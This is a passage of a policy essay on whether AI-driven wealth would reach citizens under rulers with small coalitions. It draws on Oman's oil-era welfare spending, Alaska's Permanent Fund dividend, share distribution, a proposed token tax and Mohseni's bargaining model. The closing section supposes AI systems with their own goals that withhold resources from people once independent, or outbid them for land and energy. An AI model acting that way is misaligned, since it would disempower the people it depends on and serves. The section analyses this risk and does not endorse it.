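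| Coalition size (W) | Public goods' share of revenue | Revenue needed to match W = 500,000 | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56% | 1.8 times | 19 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 12 times | 85 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 150 times | 170 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.08% | 1,300 times | 243 | 27 |

In the original version of the model, where public goods decline more gently, revenue would have to grow only 4.5-fold for a coalition of 1,000 and 40-fold for a coalition of 100. So the argument could well be right about public goods if AI brings very fast growth and the coalition doesn't become tiny, but it is much weaker for a general with twelve commanders.

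The comparison is with the past, though. A leader with half a million supporters and 12 times the revenue would provide 12 times the public goods, so people under the smaller coalition would still miss out on most of the public goods they could have had.

The example also leaves out wages. Suppose a nurse gets public services worth $10,000 a year and takes home $50,000 in pay. If AI replaces her, the government would have to give her six times as much as before to leave her no worse off, and revenue would have to grow about 74-fold instead of 12-fold.

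Even that assumes public goods could replace her pay, but she needs money for food and rent. A cash payment to everyone isn't a public good in the model's sense, because it costs more as more people receive it. In a country of a million people, a leader with a thousand essential supporters would have to hand out $1,000 for every dollar that reached a supporter. Paying only the supporters would cost a thousandth as much, so only fear of a revolt would give the leader a reason to pay everyone.

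### What growth wouldn't buy

The leader in the model provides public goods because her supporters use them too. With a thousand supporters and 12 times the revenue, each supporter would get private goods worth about $4 million. People that rich can pay for their own doctors, guards and generators, and may stop caring whether the public hospital works. The worked example assumes that supporters value public goods just as much no matter how many private goods they have, so the 12-fold figure is probably too optimistic.

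Growth helps even less with coordination goods. A free press costs a government very little, so leaders don't close newspapers to save money. If anything, revenue that needs no workers may make leaders more likely to close them, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests on oil suggested. A country's hospitals could therefore improve while its people lose some of their freedom to criticize them.

### Why Oman built schools

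The Gulf monarchies are the closest real example of narrow rule with great wealth, and they give their citizens free schooling and health care. Most Omani citizens have not lived in abject poverty for decades, but *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes taxing AI output, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens do.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014 and spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

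Oil alone didn't make Oman's rulers generous. Sultan Said, who was in power when the country found oil in the 1960s, thought schools led to rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget put 75% of spending into defense and about 2% into health and education combined.

By then, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned into a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow the sultan. In 1970 a second group began attacking the rest of the country, and the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil paid for this and for more spending on the army, and by 1976 the rebels had lost.

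British advisers strongly influenced all this, so Oman might be a special case. But Eibl and Hertog found a similar pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where an organized mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in those without such a threat. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements had no consistent benefit, and neither did threats to governments without oil.

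Oil money let Qaboos be generous, but he was generous because he feared a revolution. AI might remove that fear. If surveillance and obedient machines had made the rebellion hopeless, Sultan Said could have left his budget unchanged no matter how rich he became.

A ruler who still fears revolt may also have to share much of the wealth. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. This is a problem for an argument that relies on rulers sharing a small part of a large total.

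Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to last once a ruler has started them, because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018, and in 2020 it tripled the tax and ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance for government employees, all without a vote by its citizens.

### Alaska's dividend

People might be safer with a legal claim to a share of the income from AI than if they relied on a ruler's generosity. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, which provides some evidence on whether people can defend such a claim.

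A constitutional amendment in 1976 created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Marks (2017), in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, recounts that Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted the dividend partly to protect the fund. He hoped "a militant ring of dividend recipients" would resist any politician who tried to raid it.

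For a long time this seemed to work. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, even though the state would have paid the dividends first. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, notes that people call the dividend the third rail of Alaskan politics because tampering with it can end a political career.

The dividend also raises voter turnout. It arrives about a month before election day, and *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2022) found that a 10% increase in the payment, about $180, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among young, poor and minority voters. *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2022) also links the introduction of the dividend to higher turnout.

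But when oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend funding, cutting it from an estimated $1.36 billion to $696 million, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that had recommended such dividends to other countries partly because recipients would defend them, watched whether Alaska's legislature would override the veto, but it didn't. The state's supreme court then ruled that the dividend must compete for funding every year like any other program unless the constitution changes, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker’s 2016 veto* (2017).

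Voters did fight back in 2018, electing Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised them $6,700 each. Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?* describes the race as a single-issue vote on the size of the check. Voters never received the promised amount. In October 2026 most Alaskans received $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Keithley (2026), an advocate for larger dividends, calculates in *The Friday column* that the formula still in state law would have given them about $3,900. Walker, running for governor again, proposed ending the program with one last payment of $10,000, according to Stone (2026) in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*.

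So the recipients haven't managed to protect the full payment. The fund itself has grown to more than $80 billion, but they may not deserve much credit for that. Marks points out that Norway has protected a far larger fund without paying a dividend.

Alaska's legislators had an understandable reason for the cuts, since the money went to public services that the same voters use, and the alternative was probably new taxes. The precedent is still worrying, because the dividend was cut even though nearly every adult who receives it can vote. A ruler with a thousand essential supporters could cancel a dividend and compensate those supporters at almost no cost.

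People who lived entirely on a dividend would presumably defend it harder than people who get an extra $1,000 a year. But they would have more to fear from any official who could stop their payments, and that fear might keep them quiet about everything else.

### Shares in AI companies

Another proposal is to give people shares in AI companies or data centers. A share is private property, so a leader can't cancel it simply by leaving it out of next year's budget. If the leader needs large investors to keep building data centers, small shareholders get some protection too, because seizing their shares would alarm the large investors who own the same kind.

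However, wide ownership may not last. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and by the end of the decade a few businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. A government could prevent this concentration by forbidding people to sell their shares, but shares that nobody can sell are more like a government benefit and are easier to cancel than ordinary shares.

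Property rights also depend on courts that will enforce them against the leader. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and then used enormous tax claims to break the company up. Its small shareholders lost their money too. Even where courts are reliable, shares may bring income without influence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

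### A tax on tokens

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies usually charge for. With a 10% tax, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Each government would collect the tax on sales to customers in its country, so countries without AI companies could raise money too.

AI companies would have a reason to underreport their tokens, so the cloud companies that run the models would check the count. If they couldn't verify it, the government would charge a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. *Position* acknowledges that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A business that ran an open model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether. The United States could also threaten countries that adopted the tax, as it did when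 it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. *Position* suggests that countries adopt the tax together to weaken such threats.

The proposal exempts AI services that businesses buy from one another, to avoid discouraging investment. Taken literally, a company could replace its accountants with AI and owe no tax on the tokens. The tax would then miss much of the automation it is supposed to make up for.

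For citizens, the bigger problem is that a token tax gives the government money without guaranteeing them any of it. A leader would have no reason to repeal the tax, because she could keep collecting it and stop spending the money on the public. By itself, the tax would be another source of revenue that needs no workers. It would do more for citizens if the law required the money to go into a fund like Alaska's, but that requirement would need the same protection as the dividend. One possible advantage of the tax is that customers who saw it on their bills might watch how the government spent it, as Colombian taxpayers seem to have done.

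### Who would keep leverage longest

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine what happens to people as AI needs them less. The model assumes that AI systems act as if they have goals of their own. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with those who control it, which makes the model relevant to a leader with a small coalition.

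The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. In the version that Mohseni uses for calculations, a share x is worth

1 − e^(−sx)

to people, where s measures how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, they had everything and s was 1. They are as well off as before when sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources 12 times as productive, people need only a twelfth of them.

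Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without any help from people. If the AI doesn't care about them, the most it will give them is 1 − θ, because that is all their help is worth to it. People can therefore stay as well off as before only if

1/s < 1 − θ.

When s is 12, this holds until the AI can produce eleven twelfths of its output alone. Growth delays the point at which people start to lose, but once the AI needs no help, no amount of growth gives it a reason to share. People could still hold out if they could do enough damage to the AI, but the same damage matters less to a more productive AI.

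Some people would keep their leverage longer than others. If the AI can get the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as chips and their supply chain, has no rivals to undercut it. In Mohseni's computed example, a small elite that controls computing stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI cares nothing for it. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI cares about them a great deal. Average living standards could then rise while most people became worse off.

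These results depend on Mohseni's stated assumptions that, as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less and bargains harder, and people lose more if bargaining fails. The example of the elite also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If people kept finding new work that AI needed them to do, their leverage might never disappear. And if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people already had, people wouldn't end up worse off. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that an AI could leave people poorer without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.

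The elite in the example could be a few companies or an elected government. If a government with a large winning coalition controlled the chips, voters would share its leverage as long as they could remove it from office. Who controls computing may therefore matter more to voters than the size of their dividend.

Mohseni argues that people should secure promises about the future while they still have leverage, because a promise made later will reflect the AI's stronger position. That is a good reason to set up dividends or distribute shares early, but somebody still has to enforce the promise after the leverage is gone. If AI did the work of judges, tax officials and police, a constitutional right to a dividend would depend on what those systems were instructed to do and who could change their instructions.
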